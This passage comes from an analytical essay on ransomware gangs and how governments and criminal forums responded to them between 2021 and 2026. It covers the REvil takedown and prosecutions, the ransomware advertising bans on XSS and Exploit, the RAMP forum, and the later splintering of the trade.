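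The secret access later proved useful. The main spokesman, who called himself Unknown, had disappeared in July, and in September a member called 0_neday helped restore the websites from a backup. He didn't know that the backup included internal systems that law enforcement already controlled. Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021), a Reuters report, says a foreign partner of the United States carried out the hack, and that the FBI, Cyber Command and the Secret Service were also involved in the wider campaign.

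REvil's leak site went down again on 17 October. According to the Washington Examiner's *REvil, a Russian ransomware operation, shut down because of hackers* (2021), a member wrote that someone had hijacked the group's domain with Unknown's private keys. 0_neday wrote on a forum that the intruder was looking for him, then said he was leaving.

REvil's members could not easily have known whether Unknown had betrayed them, been caught or lost his keys. An online group whose members know each other only by nickname can replace its servers in a few weeks, but rebuilding trust is harder. *REvil Is Down—For Now* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) called the campaign a major step forward in the fight against ransomware, though, as the title indicates, REvil might return.

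### A long sentence in Texas and short ones in Russia

The affiliate who attacked Kaseya was Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian. Polish authorities arrested him on 8 October 2021. A month later the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* announced the charges against him. It also announced charges against a Russian affiliate, Yevgeniy Polyanin, over other attacks, including some on businesses and government bodies in Texas in 2019. The department had seized $6.1 million from Polyanin but believed he was abroad. Romanian police had arrested two other people connected with REvil.

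Poland extradited Vasinskyi in March 2022, and he pleaded guilty to all 11 counts. On 1 May 2024 a court in Texas sentenced him to 13 years and seven months and ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. He had taken part in over 2,500 attacks and demanded more than $700 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. (Sodinokibi is another name for REvil's ransomware.)

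Russia also acted, which was unusual. In January 2022 its security services detained 14 REvil suspects in raids across the country, after an American request about the group's leader. A senior American official said at the time that the Russians had also caught the person responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and the case largely disappeared from the news.

Only eight of the 14 went to trial. The charges at trial mainly concerned stolen payment cards, not the attacks that had angered Washington. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to prison. Security Affairs reported terms of between four and a half and six years. The court also convicted two of the four of using and distributing malicious software.

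In June 2025 a court in St Petersburg gave the other four defendants five-year sentences for card fraud against mostly American victims, and released them immediately. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) explains that their time in detention, which can't have been much more than three and a half years, counted towards their sentences. Recorded Future describes suspended sentences for REvil members, which doesn't fit these four. The court also ordered the seizure of three cars and about $1.2 million in cash, nearly all of it from one defendant, Andrei Bessonov.

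Vasinskyi and the Russian defendants were convicted of different crimes, so the gap in their sentences doesn't measure how the two countries punish the same conduct. But other criminals could still conclude that it is safer to stay out of countries that extradite to the United States. Vasinskyi was caught in one, while Polyanin, who apparently avoided them, lost a large amount of money but stayed free.

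### How collective the retaliation was

The table separates measures against DarkSide, REvil and their members from measures that also affected other criminals.

| Date | Against the attackers and their groups | Against other criminals as well |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | US seizes 63.7 bitcoins of the Colonial ransom | Justice Department gives ransomware cases a priority similar to terrorism |
| July 2021 | – | Biden presses Putin to act against cybercriminals in Russia |
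| September 2021 | – | US Treasury sanctions Suex, a cryptocurrency exchange, for handling ransom payments |
| October 2021 | Poland detains Vasinskyi; a multinational operation forces REvil offline | US convenes more than 30 countries to coordinate action on ransomware |
| November 2021 | US charges Vasinskyi and Polyanin, sanctions both and announces the $6.1 million seizure; State Department offers up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders | – |
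| January 2022 | Russia detains 14 REvil suspects | – |
| May 2024 | US court sentences Vasinskyi | – |
| October 2024 | Russian court sentences four REvil members | – |
| June 2025 | Russian court convicts four more and frees them | – |

The arrests and most of the seizures fell on the attackers and their associates. Criminals in other groups faced a higher risk of investigation and more trouble laundering money, but the measures in the right-hand column didn't directly put any of them in prison. The harm was spread across many criminals, so few of them had much reason to police others themselves.

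The change of priority may still have mattered more than anything else in the table. Tom Kellermann, a security executive who advised the Secret Service, told Reuters that treating attacks on critical infrastructure as a national security issue gave the Justice Department a legal basis to ask intelligence agencies and the military for help. Before that, he said, the military had not wanted to be involved. Any ransomware group could be targeted with these new powers. However, Kellermann evidently supported the policy, and he didn't say how often agencies used it against groups other than REvil.

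The Colonial attack also hurt other criminals in ways that no government announced. The security company Intel 471 noticed in May 2021 that BitMix, a service that disguised the origin of cryptocurrency, had apparently stopped working. DarkSide and REvil used it, but so did Avaddon, a group that had nothing to do with the attack. If BitMix closed because of the attention the attack drew, DarkSide's crime harmed Avaddon too. One large Russian-language forum had by then banned discussion of ransomware partnerships, which made it harder for every group to recruit.

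REvil, by contrast, is a poor example of an innocent bystander, because it had itself attacked JBS and Kaseya, and Reuters reported that its associates had developed DarkSide's software. The United States was already trying to stop REvil before the Kaseya attack and accelerated its efforts afterwards. Much of what looks like retaliation against the ransomware trade for the Colonial attack was therefore retaliation against REvil for its own attacks.

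American officials also set two different thresholds for retaliation. The national security policy applied to attacks on critical infrastructure, which would leave a group some reason to choose less important victims. But when the department announced the charges in November, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told criminals, "If you target victims here, we will target you." Her threat covered every American victim, from small shops to pipelines. A criminal who believed her had a reason to attack other countries, but no reason to spare American pipelines in particular. In Lessing's model, this is a crackdown that treats restrained groups only slightly more leniently, at least for those that kept attacking Americans.

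### Whether the response deterred anyone

REvil's behavior is the best evidence that retaliation frightened criminals. The group changed its rules a week after the Colonial attack and shut down in July, four days after Biden's call to Putin. But it was implicated in the JBS attack within about three weeks of changing its rules, and it returned about two months after shutting down. If American pressure caused the shutdown, the effect was temporary. As far as anyone knows, the takeover of its servers ended the group.

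That is incapacitation, which can reduce attacks without persuading anyone to hold back. TechTarget's *International Governments Push REvil Ransomware Group Offline* reports that the security company McAfee attributed 73 per cent of the ransomware it detected in the second quarter of 2021 to REvil. Any fall in attacks after October could therefore mean that the biggest group had gone and others had not yet taken over its affiliates, rather than that criminals were showing restraint.

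McAfee's figure also can't show how criminals reacted to the Colonial attack, because it covers April to June, which includes weeks before and after the attack. REvil's share would rise if frightened rivals attacked less, even if REvil itself didn't attack more. A detection is also often an attempt that the security software blocked.

The conduct of BlackMatter and ALPHV is stronger evidence, since the people behind them had the most direct experience of retaliation. If the American agencies identified them correctly, many of DarkSide's people were soon attacking organisations again. BlackMatter's victims included American critical infrastructure, and the attackers did not noticeably lower their demands. They apparently decided that the business was still worth the risk, although they may have become more careful about which infrastructure they attacked. Too few attacks became public to check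 this. Few attacks before Colonial had disrupted daily life on that scale, so a year or two without another would be little evidence that attackers had become more careful.

Ransom payments are an even less direct measure of restraint. ALPHV sometimes accepted less than it first asked for, so its demands overstate its income. Total payments could also have dropped because more victims refused to pay, even if criminals attacked just as often. Monaco used the Colonial recovery to encourage companies to contact the police quickly, and a company that does so may find an alternative to paying.

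The Russian arrests of January 2022 might have provided a better test. Russia, which usually tolerated such groups, detained 14 people at Washington's request. If the threat of arrest had continued, attacks by groups based in Russia should have fallen more than attacks by groups elsewhere. But Russia invaded Ukraine only weeks later, before any change in behaviour could show up clearly.

Russian and Ukrainian criminals had worked in the same gangs, as Vasinskyi had with REvil, and the invasion gave them reasons to fall out. Some groups took Russia's side, which could distract them from extortion or make victims more afraid of breaking sanctions by paying. All of this would reduce ransomware income even if the arrests had deterred nobody. But criminals in Russia could also reasonably guess that their government would no longer arrest people to please the Americans, which would encourage attacks.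 A rise or fall in ransomware during 2022 therefore can't show whether the arrests worked.

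## The ransomware advertising bans of May 2021 and what became of the forums

On 13 May 2021, six days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the administrator of the Russian-language forum XSS banned ransomware advertising. Exploit, its main rival, did the same a day later. Most of the big ransomware operators had looked for affiliates on these two forums, so the bans were a good test of whether forum administrators, who had much to lose in a crackdown, would police other criminals.

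### What XSS and Exploit prohibited

The XSS ban covered affiliate programmes and the rental or sale of ransomware. The administrator deleted existing threads, including those for DarkSide, REvil, Avaddon and LockBit. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* lists the administrator's four reasons: the forum was meant for technical education and research, whereas ransomware operators only wanted money; ransomware attracted newcomers who hoped to get rich without learning to code; it had generated too much hype and nonsense in the media; and it had become associated with geopolitics, extortion and government hacking.

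The administrators came close to admitting fear of a crackdown only in the last reason, and the first is hard to take seriously from a forum where members sold access to hacked companies. The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021) concluded that the administrators wanted to avoid scrutiny. DarkSide had advertised its affiliate programme on XSS, so investigators had an obvious reason to look there.

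In its statement, Exploit blamed attention from the mass media for the ransomware restriction and suggested that everything else, criminal or not, could continue.

Forums had used this kind of ban before. In 2016 a hacker posted the source code of Mirai to HackForums. Criminals used this malware to knock websites offline, and a few days after the post the forum's administrator banned advertisements for such attacks. In 2020 the forums Cracked and Nulled banned all posts about Zoom after pranksters had used the sites to organise intrusions into video meetings.

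When only XSS had banned ransomware advertising, Dmitry Smilyanets, an analyst at Recorded Future, expected the gangs to move their advertising to Exploit. Exploit banned it too, turning away customers it could have gained. The bans may have been easier because so few people had to agree to them. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the longtime administrator of XSS, who called himself Toha, created Exploit in 2006 and announced in 2018 that he was selling it. But nobody has shown that the two forums coordinated their bans.

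Many accounts include a third ban, by the English-language forum RaidForums. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* reported it at the time, as did several security companies. RaidForums' administrator later said the announcement had been a joke, and some members had played along and mocked the companies that fell for it. The forum continued to allow ransomware until it closed in April 2022. Paganini (2026), in *XSS.is, The Forum That Ran the Ransomware Supply Chain Is Down*, still repeats the mistake, saying that RaidForums followed XSS within hours. The response looks narrower than those accounts suggest, because both of the real bans came from Russian-language forums with a shared history.

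### How the ransomware groups and other members replied

REvil and Avaddon announced that they would stop advertising on forums and "go private", working with existing partners and people those partners recommended. REvil published its new rules on targets at the same time, and Avaddon's were similar. They excluded public-sector victims such as schools and health organisations, repeated the ban on attacking members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, and required affiliates to get permission before infecting anyone.

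Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, appeared to close over the following weekend. Ako's leak site redirected visitors to Google, which suggests that its owners had shut it deliberately, while Everest's went offline. The Record attributed the closures to the groups' small size. REvil and Avaddon could do without advertisements because they already had many affiliates, but a small group that still needed partners had to advertise for them.

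Another group, Babuk, compared those who changed their policies to rats leaving a ship. It urged skilled hackers to abandon the public affiliate programmes and promised a platform where independent teams could publish stolen data.

Some criminals outside the ransomware trade wanted the forums to go further. On 16 May a user called Spinus asked cybercrime forums to work together to stop ransomware groups from recruiting on them. According to Flashpoint's *Where Do Cybercriminals Stand on Ransomware Now?*, he drew on the old hierarchy of the Russian underworld, arguing that pickpockets and good hackers rank high because they spend years learning to steal unnoticed, while extortionists belong at the bottom because they need no such skill. Forum members had expressed much the same contempt after WannaCry in 2017.

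Flashpoint thinks the bans helped mainly by calming members who weren't involved in ransomware but feared the backlash from the Colonial attack. If so, the bans are a fairly clear case of bystanders' fears affecting how a forum treats offenders. But Flashpoint doesn't say how many members had complained or threatened to leave, and other members objected to the bans because they expected the forums to die without income from ransomware.

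### Deleted threads and banned accounts

The fullest account of enforcement comes from Digital Shadows, a security company now part of ReliaQuest. Its analysts checked the forums a few months after the bans and found that XSS and Exploit had deleted all the old recruitment threads. Moderators were also removing most new ones and reprimanding the people who posted them. In June, XSS users reported a man trying to sell a ransomware control panel, and a moderator closed his thread.

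The forums also banned accounts that belonged to representatives of DarkSide, Avaddon and REvil. They banned REvil's last, after the attack on Kaseya. Losing the accounts probably did the groups little harm, because DarkSide had shut down within about a day of the XSS ban, and REvil and Avaddon had already said they were leaving. In the earlier algebra, *q* was close to one because the offenders posted under their own brands and the forums could easily identify them. But *F*, the loss from exclusion, had shrunk to the value of an account that its owner no longer planned to use.

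DarkSide may have lost its account over a payment dispute rather than for bringing trouble on everyone. A member had complained that DarkSide cheated an affiliate out of his share of the ransom by giving the decryption key straight to the victim. Forums had handled that kind of complaint for years.

Enforcement was patchy from the beginning. One member shared a link to a ransomware recruitment page without consequences, and others posted source code or advertised programs for building ransomware. Members argued about whether they could discuss the subject at all, and some posted reminders of the ban in threads that only reported ransomware news. After a while the administrators, probably tired of complaints, explained that they had banned only the ransomware trade and that members could still share news and talk about the groups.

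### Advertisements for "pentesters"

Companies pay penetration testers, or pentesters, to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Ransomware groups came to use "pentester" as their usual cover term for an affiliate. In mid-July 2021, about two weeks after launching its leak site, the ransomware group AvosLocker advertised for pentesters and access brokers on a forum. A respected member objected that ransomware was banned. AvosLocker's representative replied that he had asked the administrator and that the post wasn't about ransomware, and the post stayed up.

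The representative's username was "Avos", his profile picture was the group's logo, and he had deposited a few thousand dollars with the forum. An administrator who wanted to enforce the ban could have identified him with almost no investigation.

Analysts at Flashpoint described the same evasion to The Daily Beast for *Inside the Secret Codes Hackers Use to Outwit Ransomware Cops*. They told it about a "team of experienced pentesters" that wanted to buy access to company networks, and about users who "liked" hackers' posts in the hope that the hackers would contact them privately. Vlad Cuiujuclu, one of the analysts, thought administrators treated the ban as a matter of liability. He said that if someone showed them dozens of suspicious posts, they would answer that none mentioned ransomware.

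When the former Digital Shadows team looked again in 2022, it found "almost no compliance" with the commercial bans. ReliaQuest reported many threads in which a group's representative sought pentesters, or in which a "team of pentesters" regularly bought access to large companies. Some of these buyers had positive ratings from known ransomware operators, which suggested they were affiliates.

That finding deserves some caution. ReliaQuest sells forum monitoring, and its analysts read threads, not the private chats where the deals took place. They inferred who was behind a post from logos, usernames and ratings, which is convincing for AvosLocker but much less so for an anonymous buyer. They also published no count of suspicious posts before and after the bans. "Almost no compliance" is a little too strong, since operators followed the wording of the rule by no longer naming their product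 or publishing their terms, though they kept recruiting.

Researchers at security companies admitted privately to The Daily Beast that they feared stricter enforcement, because the criminals would move to private channels where they would be extremely hard to follow.

### The trade the bans left alone

Neither forum banned initial access brokers, although ransomware affiliates were among the brokers' best customers. CrowdStrike noticed a general decline in brokers' advertisements in the first days after the bans, but Digital Shadows saw no decrease a few months later. Both could be right if brokers waited to see how strict the administrators would be and then returned. Some brokers changed their wording and offered a regular supply of "exotic" access to "serious" buyers.

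This business continued for years. One listing on XSS offered access to an American manufacturer with annual revenue of $800 million. Bidding began at $25,000, and anyone willing to pay $40,000 could have it immediately. Paganini quotes the Ransomnews Research Team, which analysed a leaked copy of the forum's database and concluded that the ban had removed loud recruitment threads and left the more valuable access trade alone. It called this "reputation management, not a change of business". (The copy contained only 7,706 accounts, while Europol put the forum's membership at more than 50,000, so it can't be complete.)

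The share of the access trade that fed ransomware is less certain. The security company Intel 471 recorded 4,878 sales listings for access and stolen credentials between June 2024 and May 2025, and could match only 70 of them, or 1.4 per cent, to companies that later appeared on leak sites. The true share must be higher, because brokers usually hide the victim's name and victims who pay quickly may never appear on a leak site. But some buyers presumably wanted access for fraud or espionage, so a forum that banned access sales would have lost a lot of business unrelated to ransomware.

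### RAMP, the forum for the banned trade

In July 2021, a new Russian-language forum called RAMP opened to host the ransomware advertising that XSS and Exploit had banned. LeMagIT's *Après la chute du forum Ramp, place à l’anxiété pour les cybercriminels* reports that Babuk's operators created the forum and identifies its founder, known as Orange, as Mikhail Matveev. RAMP's slogan advertised it as the only place that allowed ransomware.

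LockBit, Conti, AvosLocker and ALPHV all joined RAMP. It was a convenience for them, since affiliates already knew their names, but newer groups gained more. On XSS, newer groups could say only that they wanted pentesters, while on RAMP a group such as Sugar could describe its software and affiliate terms in full. The recruitment sections were busy every week for about six months.

RAMP's first crisis came in January 2022, when the older forums XSS and Exploit banned its second owner after he quarrelled publicly with LockBit's forum representative. The quarrel included accusations of leaked source code and links with the police. Eight months after the ransomware bans, a leading ransomware group still had enough influence to dispute publicly with a rival forum's owner without being the one to lose its accounts. RAMP's members began to worry about their own safety. A respected buyer of network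 access took over the forum, but Conti's collapse in May removed one of its biggest advertisers. The new administrator claimed almost 3,000 users, though an XSS user doubted that more than a few visited each day.

As RAMP declined, ReliaQuest saw more advertisements for pentesters on XSS and Exploit and suspected that some groups had moved back. If so, recruiters moved between the forums in both directions, going wherever the audience was largest and seemed safest.

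RAMP recovered, and by 2024 it had several thousand members and annual revenue of perhaps $250,000, according to Computer Weekly's *RAMP ransomware forum goes dark in probable FBI sting*. In 2025 a Qilin affiliate complained there about unpaid money.

Yelisey Bohuslavskiy of the intelligence company RedSense gives a different account of RAMP's origins. In a post summarised by Computer Weekly, he said that RAMP had close ties to people around the Russian security services. He thinks they wanted a place where the growing number of small affiliates would make themselves visible. That would fit Russia's habit of managing its cybercriminals, but he calls it an "open secret" and offers no documents. The bans are enough to explain why somebody saw an opportunity for such a forum.

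### The arrest in Kyiv and the seizure of RAMP

Police pursued XSS despite the ban. The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv* (2025) reports that French police opened their investigation in July 2021, two months after the administrator banned ransomware. On 22 July 2025, French and Ukrainian authorities arrested a 38-year-old man in Kyiv on suspicion of running the forum and seized its main domain. Ukraine's security service said that XSS's members included many criminals from REvil, LockBit, Conti and Qilin, so it evidently still associated the forum with ransomware four years after the ban.

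Police believe the suspect earned more than €7 million as a middleman. If all of that came from escrow fees of 3 to 5 per cent, he handled deals worth between €140 million and €233 million, which gives some idea of how much business an administrator stands to lose. Europol didn't name him. Krebs on Security concludes that he was probably Toha, but Sergeii Vovnenko, a former cybercriminal who had once bought equipment from Toha, said the police had arrested the wrong man.

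XSS soon reappeared at a new address. Its new managers dismissed the old moderators without explanation, reset members' balances to zero and asked for new deposits. Most established members stayed away. A user on Exploit warned that investigators now had the forum's database and two years of logs from its messaging server. A splinter forum called DamageLib appeared, and Intel 471 saw access brokers shift towards RAMP and another forum, DarkForums.

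RAMP lasted another six months. On 28 January 2026 the FBI seized its sites and put up a banner that mocked the forum with its own slogan. Its administrator, known as Stallman, confirmed the seizure on XSS and Exploit and said he wouldn't rebuild the forum. Some members accused him of working with the police, and others shared what looked like screenshots of private messages. Ten days later the security company Prodaft said it had acquired data on all 7,709 registered users. It then wrote to them, encouraging them to help identify the most active ransomware criminals.

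With RAMP gone, some members argued that XSS should lift its ban. Its administrators refused, according to Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026). Exploit also kept its ban, but ransomware operators had other places to go.

| Forum | Ransomware advertising | What became of the forum |
|---|---|---|
| XSS | Banned since 13 May 2021 | Police arrested its alleged administrator in July 2025; it relaunched and kept the ban |
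| Exploit | Banned since 14 May 2021 | Still running in early 2026 |
| RaidForums | Allowed | Closed in April 2022 |
| RAMP | Allowed from its founding in July 2021 | FBI seized it in January 2026 |
| Rehub | Allowed | Active since August 2025; open to almost anyone |
| T1erOne | Allowed | Opened in February 2026; members must show a record on other forums or pay $450 |

LockBit had been on Rehub since September 2025, and DragonForce, another ransomware group, joined on the day RAMP went down. Qilin was soon advertising for affiliates on T1erOne. During 2026, access brokers began moving their sales off public forums altogether, while extortion claims reached a record, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*.

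### What the bans bought

The bans may have made the forums that adopted them somewhat safer, but four forums are far too few to show an effect. Of the four that operated in 2021, the two that allowed ransomware are gone, while Exploit survives and XSS survives in a damaged form. However, RAMP advertised ransomware openly for four and a half years before the FBI seized it, which is longer than the four years and two months between XSS's ban and the arrest.

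Geography explains the record at least as well. Intel 471's *After disruption, XSS cybercrime forum faces loss of trust* (2025) points out that until July 2025 police had mostly gone after English-language forums and done less to those that Russian speakers used. The alleged administrator of XSS lived in Kyiv, where Ukrainian police were willing to help the French. He would probably still be free if he had lived in Moscow, whatever his forum allowed.

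The bans could have been a real sanction even if they failed to protect the forums. The administrators gave up advertising that some members considered vital, closed the accounts of three leading groups and kept the rule for years. XSS's refusal to lift it in 2026 is perhaps the best evidence that they were serious, because RAMP's displaced customers were looking for another forum at the time. But the forums seldom acted against advertisers who avoided the word "ransomware", and the ban had no measurable effect on attacks. ReliaQuest saw no slowdown in the following year. Flashpoint thought the big groups had become more subdued and were choosing less prominent victims, but its list of such groups included REvil, which was implicated in the attack on JBS that month and attacked Kaseya in July.

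Plausible deniability explains the administrators' behaviour better. An administrator who wanted to claim he had banned ransomware would delete blatant advertisements, because a screenshot of one could embarrass him, and ignore disguised ones. The observers saw almost exactly that. Deniability would also explain why AvosLocker apparently got permission in advance. The French investigation shows that the excuse didn't persuade Western police, but it may have been meant mainly for the Russian authorities. President Biden had just said that Russia bore some responsibility for dealing with ransomware, and a forum with many members in Russia had reason to give the authorities there an excuse to leave it alone.

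The bans mostly hurt new groups, whether or not the administrators intended that. LockBit could recruit on its reputation, but a new group had to attract strangers without describing what it offered. This was still possible. AvosLocker, itself new, found a way around the ban within two months, and by then RAMP had opened. An established operator might even have welcomed a rule that made it harder for competitors to start.

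Bans that hinder newcomers could still produce some restraint if newcomers are the ones who attack the wrong victims. CrowdStrike suspected that an inexperienced affiliate had attacked Colonial without properly checking what the company did. REvil and Avaddon presumably took on fewer inexperienced strangers once they went private and relied on recommendations. But Yaroslav Vasinskyi, who attacked Kaseya for REvil seven weeks after the bans, was a prolific affiliate, and a group that recruited only through trusted partners would have had good reason to keep him.

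## How enforcement and fragmentation weakened restraint, 2023 to 2026

On 19 December 2023 the American government announced that the FBI had disrupted ALPHV, a ransomware group whose developers and money launderers the FBI had linked to DarkSide. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*, ALPHV had attacked more than 1,000 victims, and the FBI offered more than 500 of them a decryption tool. The department's *FACT SHEET* on cybercrime cases later estimated that the tool had saved victims from about $68 million in ransom demands.

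ALPHV replied within hours with a message, reported by Krebs on Security (2023), that removed every restriction on its affiliates except the ban on attacking the CIS. "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere," it wrote, using "block" to mean encrypt. It also set the affiliates' share of each ransom at 90 per cent. According to HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, the group encouraged attacks on hospitals.

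This is roughly what a group that had spared hospitals out of fear would do once the crackdown it feared had happened. ALPHV kept only the rule that Russian police could enforce. But it also needed to keep its affiliates, who had just learned that the FBI had been inside its systems, and more money and more permitted victims gave them reasons to stay. It may also have wanted to frighten the FBI.

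In February 2024 the FBI, CISA and HHS updated a joint warning, CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), to add that ALPHV had named nearly 70 victims since mid-December, most commonly in health care. The agencies thought the administrator's encouragement was the likely reason health care was hit most often. They gave no separate figure for health care, so it could have been the most common sector with 15 victims or with 40.

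### Change Healthcare and the missing ransom

On 21 February 2024 ALPHV's ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a unit of the insurer UnitedHealth that handles claims and payments for US pharmacies and hospitals. The company disconnected its systems, and many health care providers struggled for weeks to get paid. ALPHV claimed to have stolen 6 terabytes of data. UnitedHealth reportedly paid $22 million, and its chief executive, Andrew Witty, confirmed to senators in May that he had decided to pay.

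It's unclear whether ALPHV's old rules would have prevented this attack, because a rule that protects hospitals doesn't obviously cover a company that processes their bills. REvil's rules had similarly not covered a software supplier whose customers included hospitals.

In early March, ALPHV's leak site displayed a notice that police had seized it. ReliaQuest suspects that the operators posted the notice themselves to keep the $22 million and cheat their affiliates. RAMP's administrator also called it an exit scam, according to the security company LevelBlue.

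Coveware's *RaaS devs hurt their credibility by cheating affiliates in Q1 2024* (2024), a quarterly review by a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, calls the scam perplexing because other groups had closed gracefully and kept their reputations for a comeback. But the scam probably made financial sense. If the affiliate was due 90 per cent, cheating him gained the operators $19.8 million on top of the $2.2 million they would have kept anyway. In exchange, they gave up their brand's future income. A brand with years ahead of it might have earned more than $19.8 million, but ALPHV's probably wouldn't have, since the FBI had already broken into the group's systems once.

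### How the takedowns scattered affiliates

LockBit accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of all victims named on leak sites before police seized its servers in February 2024. Agencies from 12 countries took part in the takedown, called Operation Cronos. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80 per cent, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the group's leaked data. Britain's National Crime Agency also published the identities of important affiliates.

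An affiliate could no longer count on a big brand to pay him or protect his identity. Coveware expected some affiliates to give up crime, others to join a new group, and a growing number to work alone with leaked ransomware code from Conti and Babuk. Coveware's *Ransomware actors pivot away from major brands in Q2 2024* (2024) found that lone operators made up 10 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2024. They still accounted for 9 per cent in early 2025, according to Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025).

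A lone operator has no partner who can expel him. Affiliates who stay in partnerships have also become harder to discipline, because they have many other groups to join. If an affiliate who earns $1 million a year needs a month to find a new group, expulsion costs him about $83,000, far less than the $5 million in the earlier example. Almost any lucrative attack would then be worth the risk.

The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that started in September 2025, shows how little a lost dispute can matter. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) says the group's founder was an affiliate who left Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, the same sum as in the complaint that RAMP dismissed in July 2025. He set up a rival that offered affiliates a 90 per cent share, against the usual 70 to 80 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For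 Market Supremacy* (2026) reports 383 attacks by The Gentlemen and 363 by Qilin in the third quarter of 2026. Not everyone could have done this, because his group started with access to about 14,700 network devices that it had already broken into.

Many other groups don't last long enough to build a reputation. RansomHub was among the market leaders when its servers went offline around 2 April 2025, little more than a year after it had appeared. Orova appeared in July 2026 and named 35 victims in August but only two in September.

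The takedowns also weakened the business motive for restraint. Investigators found that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Hunters International, a successor to the group Hive, posted data from some of Hive's victims who had paid. If victims stop believing any group's promises, a group earns less by looking reliable and has less reason to apologise after an embarrassing attack.

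### More groups and less money

Check Point Research counts the groups that name victims on leak sites. Its figures for the third quarter of 2026 appear in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The others come from Check Point's own quarterly reports, including *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*.

| Quarter | Active groups | Victims named | Share of the ten largest groups |
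|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 51 | 977 | 68% |
| July to September 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 57% |
| January to March 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% |
| April to June 2026 | 91 (first published as 93) | 2,139 | well over half |
| July to September 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% |

Other companies count groups differently but also found growth. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) found 49 active groups in the third quarter of 2024 and 77 a year later. The security company Black Kite counted 146 by June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

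But fragmentation hasn't been steady. In early 2026 the ten largest groups held a bigger share than before LockBit fell, because the survivors had absorbed other groups' affiliates. In the third quarter, 42 groups named their first known victims. The number of groups also overstates the number of separate criminals. NCC Group, a security company quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026), calls the newcomers newly observed brands because experienced affiliates may be running them.

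Police action probably explains the early fragmentation better than the latest surge. The security company Secureworks attributed the scattering of affiliates in 2024 to the operations against ALPHV and LockBit, according to SC Media's *Ransomware double-extortion group listings peaked in 2024, report finds*. By late 2026, starting a group had become easier for other reasons. Many attackers now only steal data, so they don't need to develop or run encryption software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026), Rebecca Moody of the research company Comparitech credits AI for the rapid rise of N0n, a group first seen in September 2026 that claimed the most attacks of any group in November.

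Total ransom payments, by contrast, fell from a record $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The 2025 figure may rise to $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments; its 2024 figure also rose for this reason. Only 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share Chainalysis had recorded. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the incidents it handled in late 2026 ended without payment. The largest group accounted for 21 per cent of Coveware's cases in early 2024, but no group accounted for more than 6 per cent in late 2026.

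Claimed attacks grew by half in 2025, so payments per claimed attack fell by between a third and two-fifths. That alone doesn't weaken the threat of exclusion. If every attack earns 39 per cent less, the affiliate in the earlier example gains $2.44 million from the provocative attack, and his future income falls from $5 million to $3.05 million. An 80 per cent chance of losing that income is still just enough to deter him.

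The takedowns may therefore have done some good even if they weakened restraint, because criminals who give up ransomware don't attack hospitals. Hunters International told its affiliates in late 2024 that ransomware had become unpromising and "extremely risky", and that the group would soon close.

### Avoiding the United States

Some groups still seem to fear Western police, but the fear affects where they attack more than whom they spare. LockBit relaunched in September 2025 with terms that let affiliates attack sectors other groups usually forbid, according to Evans, an analyst at ReliaQuest. Americans once made up more than half of LockBit's victims, but only about 21 per cent in early 2026, when LockBit named more victims in Italy, Brazil and Turkey.

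Check Point thinks LockBit is probably avoiding the countries that pursue it, though it may instead have attracted affiliates from other places. The Gentlemen had an even lower share of victims in the United States, at 13 per cent against an average of about 50 per cent for all groups. Check Point attributes that mainly to where the group's compromised devices happened to be.

If LockBit's shift was deliberate, it fits Lisa Monaco's 2021 threat to pursue anyone who attacked Americans. A group that leaves the United States alone gains little from also sparing hospitals elsewhere.

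### Crews that want to be noticed

Some of the most provocative attackers belong to the English-speaking crews Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$, even though criminals who live in Western countries should be the easiest to deter. Police can arrest them directly and don't need other criminals to restrain them. Coveware noted that police had arrested numerous members of Scattered Spider by early 2025. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old linked to ShinyHunters, and Jordanian authorities reportedly detained another alleged member.

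The names overlap, and one crew calls itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the crew's members phone a company's employees, pretend to be from the IT department and send them to a fake login page that captures their passwords and security codes. The crew steals data and demands money. It also threatens executives and their children, and sometimes falsely reports a bomb threat or hostage-taking at a target's address, hoping to draw armed police there.

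Allison Nixon, research director at the security consultancy Unit 221B, says that all the crew's known members come from the Com, a loose network of chat groups on Discord and Telegram. On days when they had no new victim to announce, they posted death threats to keep the police and journalists interested. A Russian-speaking operator would normally see police attention as a drawback, but someone who wants to impress his friends may welcome it. A more shocking attack may therefore appeal to him more, even though it raises his risk of arrest.

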